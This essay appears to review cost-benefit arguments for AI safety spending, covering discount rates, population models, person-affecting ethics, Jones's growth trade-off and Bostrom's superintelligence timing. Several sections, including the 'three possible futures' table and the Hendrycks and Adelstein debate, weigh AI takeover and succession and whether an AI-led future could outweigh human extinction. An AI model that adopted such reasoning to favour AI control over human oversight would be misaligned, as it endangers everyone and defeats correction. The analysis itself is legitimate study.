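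This reasoning applies poorly to AI if speed itself creates danger. A company that shortens its safety tests to release a system sooner raises the yearly risk, so halving the time does not necessarily halve the total risk. The 2024 version lists such direct effects of acceleration, along with extreme policy failures, as the exceptions to its conclusion. It also concerns acceleration that speeds up every sector equally, but a race to build more powerful AI may advance AI capabilities faster than safety research.

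Thorstad has two further objections to Aschenbrenner's model. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, although engineered viruses and misaligned AI come from technology, and some safety technologies are themselves dangerous. A device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it. Second, the decline in risk depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, which they have little incentive to do when other countries share the benefit. The growth models make it plausible that the risk will fall eventually, but they give little reason to expect it to reach 0.01% within a century or two.

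For spending on AI safety, the most relevant possibility is that AI itself will end the perils. Thorstad mentions Bostrom's version of this idea, in which AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk, but he leaves it aside as too complex for his paper. AI systems that reliably did what people intended could design vaccines, detect secret weapons programmes and improve the safety of their successors, but they could also help attackers. A single authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also make a bad regime permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe.

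Reducing risk can save a large expected future even though nobody can be confident that AI would keep the risk at 0.01% for a million years. If there is a 10% chance that surviving this century leads to risk that low, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth about one century of human existence. At a 1% chance, it is worth about ten years, which is still 20 times its value under a constant 20% risk. The size of the expected future depends mainly on the probability of a very safe world, and the average risk that experts foresee provides little information about that probability.

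*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about uncertainty. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which his colleague Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should average the futures they imply, 1,000 years and 10,000 years. The average, 5,500 years, corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. This argument increases the value of cutting risk by a given number of percentage points, but not the value of removing a given fraction of the risk, which is f × v at every constant hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard is a strong reply to Thorstad only if it includes the possibility that risk is high now and very low later.

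### Corrections to published estimates

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies these ideas to well-known calculations, including one by Bostrom. Bostrom imagines Earth supporting a billion people for a billion years, or 10^16 lives in total. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as if the present generation controlled it. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk must be below about two in a million per century, and no action today can guarantee that.

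Bostrom's multiplication is correct if humanity can expect a billion more years once it survives the present century. He assumes, without saying so, that later risk is negligible, which may be an error.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who multiply the reduction in risk from their $250 billion programme by a million years of human life. But a world saved from an engineered pandemic remains exposed to AI, nuclear war and other threats. Thorstad includes these other risks and counts only the reduction in risk during the current century. If the total risk is 20% a century, the cost per year of life rises from $0.125–$5 to $250–$1,000 on the assumptions most favourable to the spending. With a lower estimate of the biological risk, it rises from $18–$50 to $35,000–$100,000.

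Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, about $100 per year of life, and the spending fails by that standard. A rich country that values a year in full health at $100,000 would still approve it in both cases. If the total risk is 1% a century, the less favourable estimate falls to between $1,800 and $5,000. His correction matters a lot to a donor choosing between charities, but much less to a government that compares costs with what its own citizens pay for safety.

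His third correction concerns how many people will be born. Published estimates are usually based on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, but birth rates in rich countries have fallen far below what it would take to reach that number. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and women in South Korea had 1.1 in 2022. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66 children per woman. If two children per woman keep the population stable, each generation is 17% smaller than the one before, and all later generations together are about five times the size of the first. Geruso and Spears project 20 to 30 billion future people in total, even with no risk of extinction.

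With 30 billion future people, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 30 million of them in expectation. On this projection, population decline limits the future more than a 20% hazard does. Thorstad thinks a reversal is unlikely, since birth rates are also falling in groups with large families, and washing machines and fertility treatment have not raised birth rates. But nobody has good evidence about family size in the year 3000. A 1% chance that the population returns to ten billion and stays there for a million years would add a trillion people to the expected total. The projection is therefore a good reason to doubt that humanity will fill the available space, but it does not rule that out.

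### Later events that cancel the benefit

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, asks how present actions can make a lasting difference when later events could cancel their effects. He calls these exogenous nullifying events. If a safety programme prevents extinction this century but an unrelated disaster causes it in the next, the programme makes no difference after the disaster. Its effect could also end if, for example, humanity would have gone extinct without the programme but another intelligent species would have replaced it and lived equally well.

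Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing an existential catastrophe raises by p the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. After that, in his optimistic scenario, people settle the stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Leaving aside a far-off date when the universe becomes uninhabitable, the expected value of the research is

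p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here v_e is the yearly value of life on Earth (6 billion healthy life-years), v_s is the yearly value of each settled star (300 million), n(t) is the number of stars reached by time t, and r is the yearly probability of a nullifying event. The research has the higher expected value if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on. Changing only that assumption lowers the threshold to about 0.15% a century.

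Both thresholds assume that research reduces risk very little. Tarsney's result implies that $1 million raises the chance of survival by about 2 in 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the same amount spent on AI safety raises it by 1 in 100 million, half a million times as much. If they are right, the research is the better use of the money whenever r is below about 0.6% a year, which is a 45% risk per century, even if nobody ever leaves the Earth. Neither figure has good evidence behind it, so the dispute is as much about what the money achieves as about the length of the future.

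Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value and accept tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, but that on some plausible views of the world the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

### Smaller catastrophes with permanent effects

Everything so far assumes that extinction is special because humanity would recover from a lesser disaster. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that most standard models of population do not support this assumption. They compare risks by dividing the share of the long-run population that a disaster would remove by the share of the present population it would kill. This ratio is 1 for extinction and close to zero for a disaster from which the population fully recovers.

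The result depends on what determines the number of children people have.

- **Resources.** In the model named after the economist Thomas Malthus, land and other natural resources limit the population. After a disaster the survivors have more land each, can afford more children, and return to the old limit.
- **Social norms.** If families aim for a customary size regardless of income, a disaster that kills half the population leaves it permanently half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1.
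- **Wages and wealth.** In a model by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, survivors are richer but also give up more pay when they stay at home with children. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, disasters that kill more than 13% of people lower the long-run population by an even larger proportion. They warn against relying on the exact figures.

A nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half of all buildings and machines would leave each survivor with the same wage and wealth as before. The survivors would have no economic reason to change the size of their families, so the loss would be permanent in the model based on wages and wealth.

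Alexandrie and Eden use that model to design an alternative to extinction prevention, which is to save lives and add enough capital to keep wages the same. Saving a life with mosquito nets costs about $5,000, and adding one person's share of the world's capital costs $40,000. If the resulting increase in population lasts for ever, and 10^24 people would otherwise live, then $100 adds 275 billion future lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic defence. Alexandrie and Eden do not compare it with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, which is nearly four times higher than the 275 billion.

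If only social norms matter, saving one person in a million today also adds one in a million to every later generation, without anyone having to supply extra capital. Counting future generations therefore multiplies the benefits of every life-saving programme by the same number, so it cannot change their ranking. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, mosquito nets save three times as many lives per $100 as AI safety does, just as when only living people counted.

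Alexandrie and Eden admit that their calculation requires the economics of family life to stay as they are today indefinitely, and that new ways of reproducing could change them. Their ratio also ranks programmes correctly only if governments have already divided their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk does the same amount of good for living people. Public budgets for AI safety are tiny, which suggests that governments have not divided their money this way.

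The larger difficulty is that in a future of 10^24 people, humanity or its successors fill the available space, so resources limit the population. Selection for large families could lead to this, or AI could multiply labour and machines until land or energy runs out. Deaths today would not permanently reduce such a population. They would do so mostly in futures where birth rates stay low, which contain far fewer people. Alexandrie and Eden's case against treating extinction as unique is therefore strong for futures of modest size, but weak for the vast futures that account for most of the far-future term.

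Even in a future limited by resources, they point out, other actions could have permanent effects. Because space is expanding, each year's delay in settling other galaxies puts about 2 × 10^−8 per cent of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, so starting a year earlier would increase the eventual population by the same percentage. Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth as much as starting five million years earlier.

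## Would the future be good, and whose welfare would it contain?

The calculations so far have treated every future life as a gain and a world after the catastrophe as worth nothing. Both assumptions are open to doubt. The benefit of cutting the risk depends on the difference between two expected values:

**far-future term = expected value of the future if humanity avoids the catastrophe − expected value if the catastrophe happens**

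If humanity's future without the catastrophe would be bad on balance, its value is negative, and a larger population makes it worse. If something of value would continue after the catastrophe, the analyst has to subtract that value from the value of humanity's future without it. An asteroid strike and an AI takeover could kill the same number of people and still have very different far-future terms.

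### Is the future good on balance?

Most longtermist calculations assume the future will be good, and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) does so explicitly. One reason for optimism is that people usually try to make their own lives go well, and few want suffering for its own sake. Another is that many societies have abandoned slavery and other cruel practices that once seemed normal.

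Animal suffering is a strong reason to doubt that the future would be good. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, says that tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery, which may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If five such animals are alive for each person, total welfare is negative when one animal's misery outweighs a fifth of one person's happiness. Animal farming today is weaker evidence about the far future, because a richer society could make meat without animals, but it shows that prosperous, free societies can cause suffering on a huge scale.

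Wild animals are far more numerous. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh puts sentient vertebrates at 1,000 to 100,000 for every human, and cites an argument by O'Brien that most wild animals may suffer more than they enjoy. This alone is no reason to think human survival bad, because wild animals would go on living as before if a pandemic ended humanity. Their existing suffering appears in both expected values and cancels out, so wild animals affect the comparison only through the changes people would make to their lives. People might learn to relieve the suffering, or they might spread it by taking ecosystems to other planets.

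If most future minds are digital, their treatment will matter more than anything that happens to animals. MacAskill describes a future in which people own digital beings as they own software today, and may do what they like with them. The future would lose much of its potential value if these beings' lives were much worse than they could have been, even if they did not suffer.

Bad values could also become permanent. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and rivals overthrew them, but MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove both causes of change. A world government could train an AI system to enforce a fixed constitution, give it control of robot police and armies, and keep copies of the original system to check that later versions had not drifted. He also thinks a world dictator would probably be more sadistic or psychopathic than the average person. But a good constitution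 could last just as long, so this possibility also makes the best futures better.

Whether the future would be good also depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. MacAskill estimates, allowing for uncertainty about ethics, that suffering deserves four to ten times as much. If all experiences were equally intense, a future would then be bad on balance if suffering made up more than 20% of experience (at a weight of four) or 9% (at a weight of ten). He still expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate harm. The expected value of the future is probably positive, but the evidence is weak.

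Doubt about whether the future would be good does little to stop the far future from dominating the cost-benefit analysis. Suppose there is a 55% chance of 100 trillion good lives and a 45% chance of 100 trillion equally bad ones. The expected value is still 10 trillion good lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. If the percentages were reversed, the far-future term would be just as large but would count against survival.

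### Good futures that fall short

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that a future could be good and still achieve only a small share of what was possible. Forethought expresses this as a product, S × F. S is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future nearly worthless. F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best future that humanity could realistically reach. MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own views, sets S at 80% and F at 10%:

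- Removing the whole risk of catastrophe adds 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value.
- Making every surviving future as good as the best adds 80% × 90%, or 72%.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely. The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. It is 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, but nearly 10,000 if S is 99% and F is 1%.

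Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to think F could be as low as 10%, though that may seem too pessimistic. They imagine a world of a hundred billion happy, free people without war, in which animals and digital minds suffer very little. They argue that even this world might miss most of the possible value, for example by staying small when it could have filled a galaxy, or by misunderstanding what makes a digital life go well. They treat value as a product of many factors, so one serious failure can eliminate most of it. Smaller failures also compound, so a world that scored 60% on each of five factors would achieve only 8% of what was possible. This argument is much weaker if value levels off as the population grows.

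They define one future as more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction would be better than getting the worse future for certain. Someone who values the happy world at 10% of the best future must therefore think that an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, has more expected value than the happy world for certain. They add that nobody has to accept such a gamble, because imposing large risks on other people may be wrong. But a cost-benefit analysis that only adds up expected welfare cannot include that objection.

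Survival still matters when F is low. If a surviving future achieves a tenth of what is possible, and that tenth contains 10^23 lives, saving it is worth 10^23 lives. But AI safety spending then competes with work to raise F, which can be justified by benefits to the same future people. With S at 80% and F at 10%, adding one percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one to S. However, F may be harder to improve, and nobody knows how much a billion dollars would add to it. Rights for digital minds and rules for dividing up space need political and often international agreement, whereas a single company or foundation can pay for safety research. MacAskill regards this difficulty as the strongest objection to his argument, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

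Forethought also gives a reason to value survival itself less. Worlds that need saving from catastrophe are probably badly run in other ways. In its illustrative example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The average F is 10%, but 95% of the catastrophes that a safety programme could prevent are in the badly run world. The average F in the futures it saves is therefore only 1.9%, and the programme is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would imply. Forethought acknowledges that the correlation could run the other way. If powerful AI turns out to need little computing power, a takeover is more likely, but a civilisation that survived could also create more value with the same resources.

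### If AI systems outlive humanity

Even after an ordinary extinction, the second expected value might not be zero. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if people died out but most other mammals survived. He puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe, if nobody from Earth did, at around 50%. If both chances are one half and the replacements would do as well as humanity, preventing human extinction is worth only a quarter as much as it would be otherwise. The long delay would matter little, since waiting 100 million years would put only about 2% of the reachable universe out of reach, on Alexandrie and Eden's figure for the expansion of space.

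After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably replace human civilisation with one of their own, so MacAskill concludes that a takeover is bad in the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than a human-led one. Some longtermists already define the future in a way that includes AI systems. *Discussion Thread*, which opened a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines "we" as all intelligent life originating on Earth, because most of the expected value is probably in worlds where digital minds flourish. The 10^45 lives in Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate are also digital minds. An analyst who uses that estimate for the human-led future cannot consistently assume that the minds in an AI-led future count for nothing.

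In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacks total utilitarianism, which applies the total view without favouring any species. If AI systems can feel, and can turn a given amount of energy into more happiness than people can, total happiness is greatest when they get all the resources. He cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom call such systems "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and leaves humans 0.01%. He thinks utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AI systems would almost certainly choose the AI systems.

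Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction, but he fears that they would risk it. For instance, if the public voted to keep people in control, these utilitarians might still release AI systems that could take over, because they trusted those systems' values more. As evidence that such views are common, he cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. But this estimate is not a survey result. Hendrycks also quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who says that people should not resist succession by AI. He classes Sutton with those who want to maximise intelligence, so Sutton's view is not evidence about sums of welfare.

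One of the writers he criticises is Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) does argue that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because it could be wiser and more virtuous than people. But Adelstein would first require strong evidence that the systems were not scheming, a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and a willingness to revise their values. Under his proposal, humans could keep control of nearby resources. He thinks the default path would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would, because people might deny rights to vast numbers of digital minds.

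These conditions fairly answer the charge that Adelstein wants AI to replace people, but they do not remove the worry about gambling. He guesses that an unguided future is worth less than 10% of one that compromises among moral theories, and that the compromise future is worth less than 10% of the best one. Together, these guesses imply that the unguided future is worth less than 1% of the best. On those figures, expected value alone would favor a 1% chance of the best future over the unguided one, even with a 99% chance of extinction. Adelstein does not recommend this gamble.

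Other replies appear in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter points out that a misaligned system would pursue whatever goals it had, and these might not include anyone's wellbeing, even its own. Another says that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing or might suffer. The same commenter accuses Hendrycks of rejecting impartiality only because he dislikes its conclusions, and notes that slave owners would have disliked them too. The first two replies depend on what AI systems would be like. They give a utilitarian good reasons to prevent a takeover today, but if AI systems turned out differently, the total view would favour replacement, as Hendrycks argues.

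### Three possible futures

A small example shows how much depends on those facts. Suppose that there are only three possible futures:

- **Human-led.** People stay in control, and the future contains 100 trillion good lives, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate.
- **AI-led with welfare.** AI systems take over and kill everyone, and their own welfare is worth as much as A trillion good human lives.
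- **AI-led without welfare.** AI systems take over and kill everyone, but feel nothing, so the future is worth zero.

Let q be the probability that the systems have welfare if they take over. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $100 of AI safety spending cuts the risk by one in a trillion. The expected gain from $100, in lives, is then

100 − q × A

| Value of the AI-led future if the systems have welfare | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
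|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion good lives | 95 | 90 | 75 |
| 500 trillion good lives | 50 | 0 | −150 |
| As bad as 200 trillion good lives are good | 120 | 140 | 200 |

In the first row, AI welfare makes extinction a somewhat smaller loss, and safety spending still does thousands of times better than mosquito nets. In the second row, the spending is worthless at q = 20% and harmful above that. In the third row, the AI systems would suffer, so preventing a takeover is worth more than if they felt nothing.

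Saving people alive today adds only 0.008 lives per $100 to these figures. So in the second row, if q rose from 20% to just 20.002%, a takeover that killed all eight billion of them would count as a gain.

The result also depends on how good the human-led future would be. If people wasted most of its potential and it was worth only 10 trillion good lives, safety spending would be harmful once q passed 20%, even if an AI-led future was worth 50 trillion. MacAskill's pessimism about F therefore weakens the long-term case against a takeover, unless AI systems would waste as much.

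There are good reasons to put A below 100. AI systems that seized power would probably not have welfare as their goal. A human-led future could also contain happy digital minds, so preventing a takeover would not mean giving up their welfare. Even at q = 50%, the AI-led future would have to be worth more than twice as much as the human-led one to reverse the result. On present evidence, reducing takeover risk looks good for the far future. But a 1% chance that an AI-led future would be worth 1,000 times as much as the human-led one would reverse the result, unless the analyst allows for a similar chance that people would create such a future.

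### Ways to keep human extinction a loss

An analyst could avoid the problem by counting only humans. The AI-led future is then always worth zero, and $100 always saves 100 lives. *Why I am not a successionist* defends something close to this as a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for one's own family, but concedes that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. The rule also ignores nonhuman suffering, so a human-led future with trillions of digital minds in misery would score as well as one without them. Counting only humans also would not shrink the far-future term enough to matter, because biological humans filling the Milky Way would still number 10^36.

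Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that weights each individual's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to the person judging. A commenter in the forum thread objects that people tend to be closer to others of their own sex or race, so the theory might justify prejudice. The commenter also says that the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Such weights would probably also remove most of the far-future term, since people born 10,000 years from now will have little connection to anyone alive today.

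An analysis could also value human survival itself, separately from the sum of welfare. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings. AI systems might have those qualities too, and Lavazza and Vilaça consider a successor that could preserve humanity's value if extinction became unavoidable. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, and that the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. It is unclear whether those others would have to be human.

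The size of this separate value is also a problem. The value would have to exceed 150 trillion lives to reverse the worst result in the table, and 10^45 lives to outweigh 10^45 happy digital minds. A value as large as the second would justify almost any sacrifice by present people for a tiny cut in extinction risk. A smaller value would avoid this but would not outweigh the largest estimates of AI welfare.

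The analyst could instead leave AI welfare out until there is good evidence that AI systems can feel. Hendrycks says some models behave as if they experience pleasure and pain, but there is no conclusive proof. The objection is that leaving AI welfare out treats the probability of sentience as zero, which the evidence does not support either. Requiring good evidence would also exclude the digital minds in a human-led future and give people no reason to treat them well. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the effect of safety spending would also fail that requirement.

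Uncertainty about AI sentience is still a reason to prevent a takeover. People who remain in control can give AI systems rights and resources later if they learn that the systems can feel, but no one could undo a takeover that killed everyone. This argument assumes that people would act on the evidence, and their treatment of farmed animals is a reason to doubt that.

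## Is there any loss when possible people never exist?

Every estimate of the far-future term so far has counted it as a loss when a good life never begins. Person-affecting views reject that assumption. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed them up in a 1973 slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, states the second half as a principle: if all else is equal, we may create people who would enjoy good lives, but we are not required to.

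The principle is attractive because when a couple decides against having a child, no child misses out. The main intuition against it is that a new life could contain the same love, knowledge and achievement that make existing lives worth living.

The principle extends to probabilities. Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that these views typically never require anyone to raise the chance that extra people will exist. Preventing extinction raises that chance, but on a person-affecting view this is not a benefit, so the value to future people in the net-benefit formula is zero. $100 spent on AI safety then saves 0.008 lives, instead of the 100 it would save on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate.

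A cost-benefit analysis can leave out possible people only if the value of each one's existence is almost exactly zero. If each of 100 trillion possible people counted for 1/12,500 as much as a living person, together they would count as much as everyone alive today.

### Different choices create different people

Person-affecting views have trouble with the example of leaking nuclear waste, though they seem to handle it better than discounting does because the million people the leak would kill in 1,000 years will exist. A decision about nuclear waste changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after 1,000 years a careful policy and a careless one would have led to entirely different populations. The victims of the careless policy would never have lived under the careful one, so if their lives were good until the leak, the careless policy made none of them worse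 off.

Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It follows from two claims that many defenders of person-affecting views accept:

1. Existing cannot be better for a person than never existing.
2. An outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody.

Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose illness will make life barely worth living, or wait three months and have a different, healthy child with a wonderful life. The first claim implies that existing is not better for the healthy child than never existing. Waiting is not better for anyone else either, so the second claim implies that it is not better at all. Yet most people think she should wait.

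Some philosophers hold narrow person-affecting views, which allow a woman who could have either a sick child or a different, healthy child to choose either. Wide person-affecting views require her to have the healthier child if she has one at all. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham pairs each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, so the sick child counts as worse off than the healthy child who could have existed instead. He argues that his account solves the non-identity problem and Parfit's other puzzles about population.

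Neither wide nor narrow views treat the absence of later generations as a loss, but they differ on whether it matters how well those generations live. On a wide view, if people will exist in 500 years anyway, it matters whether they live under a permanent dictatorship. Much of MacAskill's case for improving the future therefore still holds, except for the value of filling more of space with people. On a narrow view, most of his case fails beyond the next few generations, because policies that improve the future also change who is born.

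### Happy lives and miserable lives

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating miserable people. Most defenders of person-affecting views accept an asymmetry: we need not create a person whose life would be good, but we must not create one whose life would be full of suffering.

If the asymmetry is applied to the whole future, the far-future term can return as a negative number. Suppose 1% of Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion future lives would be miserable. Those trillion lives count as a loss, and the 99 trillion good ones count for nothing. Spending $100 on AI safety cuts the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, so in expectation it leads to one miserable life and saves only 0.008 living people. The far-future term again dominates the analysis, but it now counts against preventing extinction.

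A defender could let good lives cancel miserable ones in the same future, without counting any surplus of good lives. The future in this example would then be neutral. But suppose, as in an earlier example, that there is a 55% chance of 100 trillion good lives and a 45% chance of 100 trillion equally bad ones. The good future counts as zero and the bad one counts in full, so survival has an expected value of minus 45 trillion lives. To avoid this, the defender would have to let good lives in one possible future cancel bad lives in another. That rule is coherent, but it looks designed to make the answer zero. An analyst who drops the far-future term on person-affecting grounds needs some such rule, or must say that miserable future lives do not matter either.

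### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley's argument is meant to refute every person-affecting view, narrow or wide. In his cases, numbers represent lifetime wellbeing, and a life with wellbeing above zero is worth living. On a narrow view, it is permissible to create either Amy with a wellbeing of 1 or Bobby with 100 if those are the only options. He then adds a third option.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
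| Amy alone | 1 | never exists |
| Bobby alone | never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Creating Amy alone seems wrong, because creating both her and Bobby would give her ten times as much wellbeing and give him a good life too. Creating both also seems wrong, because creating Bobby alone looks better. But if only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding the option of creating both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before, even though nobody may choose the added option.

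A defender of narrow views can explain that last result fairly well. When creating both is an option, Amy can complain about a life at 1, because she could have had 10. If both are created, Bobby can complain that he could have had 100. Only creating Bobby alone leaves nobody with a complaint.

Wide views have more trouble with choices made at different times. Suppose a woman first decides whether to create Amy at 1, and many years later decides whether to create Bobby at 100. She creates Amy and declines to create Bobby. A wide view would forbid this result if she chose it in a single step. If it also forbids the result here, she must create Bobby just because she once created Amy. By the same reasoning, a woman who had earlier declined to create a child at 101 would now be forbidden to create Bobby at 100. If the view permits the result here, it lets her reach in two steps a result that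 it forbids her to choose in one. The view could make permissibility depend on what she foresaw or intended, but Thornley doubts that intentions ever affect what is permissible.

Some critics reply that the argument treats Amy and Bobby as if they already existed and were waiting for someone to choose them. Thornley answers by describing each option as a choice between pairs of egg and sperm cells, and the same difficulties arise. In his paper on fission, he argues that when one person divides into two, person-affecting views either face versions of their rivals' problems or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

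Another reply is that we can have duties to actual people without ranking possible ones. Someone can devote their efforts to people who exist or certainly will, and owe possible people only minimal consideration. Ordinary ideas about parenthood work this way. Nobody has to have children, but it is wrong to have a child carelessly when a little effort would have meant having a much happier one. Creating Amy and then refusing to create Bobby is objectionable if it shows that kind of carelessness, and less so if choosing differently would have required a real sacrifice. This makes intentions matter, which Thornley resists but many people would accept.

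The reply suits governments quite well, because they are accountable to existing citizens and do not need a theory of every possible population. But it justifies a choice of priorities without showing that lost future lives have no value. Someone who preferred the total view could defend that choice in the same way.

Thornley concludes that governments should do more to reduce the risk of extinction this century. His dilemma does not show how much more, because any reason to create happy people could be far weaker than the reason to save living ones. But with 100 trillion possible people, even a very weak reason could make the far-future term dominate.

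### Faster growth and longer lives

Leaving future people out of the analysis removes the largest benefit of AI safety, but the benefits AI might bring to people alive today still count. If AI could cure most diseases, some people alive today would die during any delay in developing it. On the total view these deaths matter much less, because 40 more years for an existing person are worth no more than a new life of 40 equally good years.

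About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of everyone alive. If AI could have prevented all these deaths, delaying it by a year would cause as many expected deaths among people alive today as raising the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, lets society choose how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Another year is worthwhile as long as

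δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, v(c) is now about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should start. Since v(c) rises as people get richer, society should stop once v(c) reaches 10.

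How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, θ.

| Curvature | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| θ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| θ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, it costs 12% of consumption, and society should never start at any of these curvatures. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

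When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. On his figures for θ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%, compared with keeping today's consumption forever. At θ = 3, the limit is 8%. Both limits are calculated here from his inputs. Poorer people have more to gain. At θ = 1, someone who lives on less than about $15,000 a year should accept even the 2% yearly risk.

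Longer lives raise the acceptable risk sharply because this ceiling does not limit their value. Better medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away, so the gain and the loss are in the same units. If AI would extend everyone's remaining life from 40 to 80 years of the same quality, people would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death without discounting, whatever the value of θ.

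The number of people cancels out of Jones's condition because a larger population loses more in an extinction and gains more from growth. This holds only if AI is the sole route to the extra wealth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also raise consumption 55-fold in about 200 years. People born after that would gain little from rushing AI and could lose everything, so counting them makes the gamble look worse.

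In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include both growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. According to a correction added in August 2025, an error in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing is best.

### When should living people want superintelligence?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people alive today would benefit from launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

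His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. He assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

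(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 2.9%, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit on x would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

In practice, developers could wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model has the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die at a constant rate. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

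p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The table uses this formula to give the best delay in years.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
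| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31 | 21 | 15 | 4.8 |

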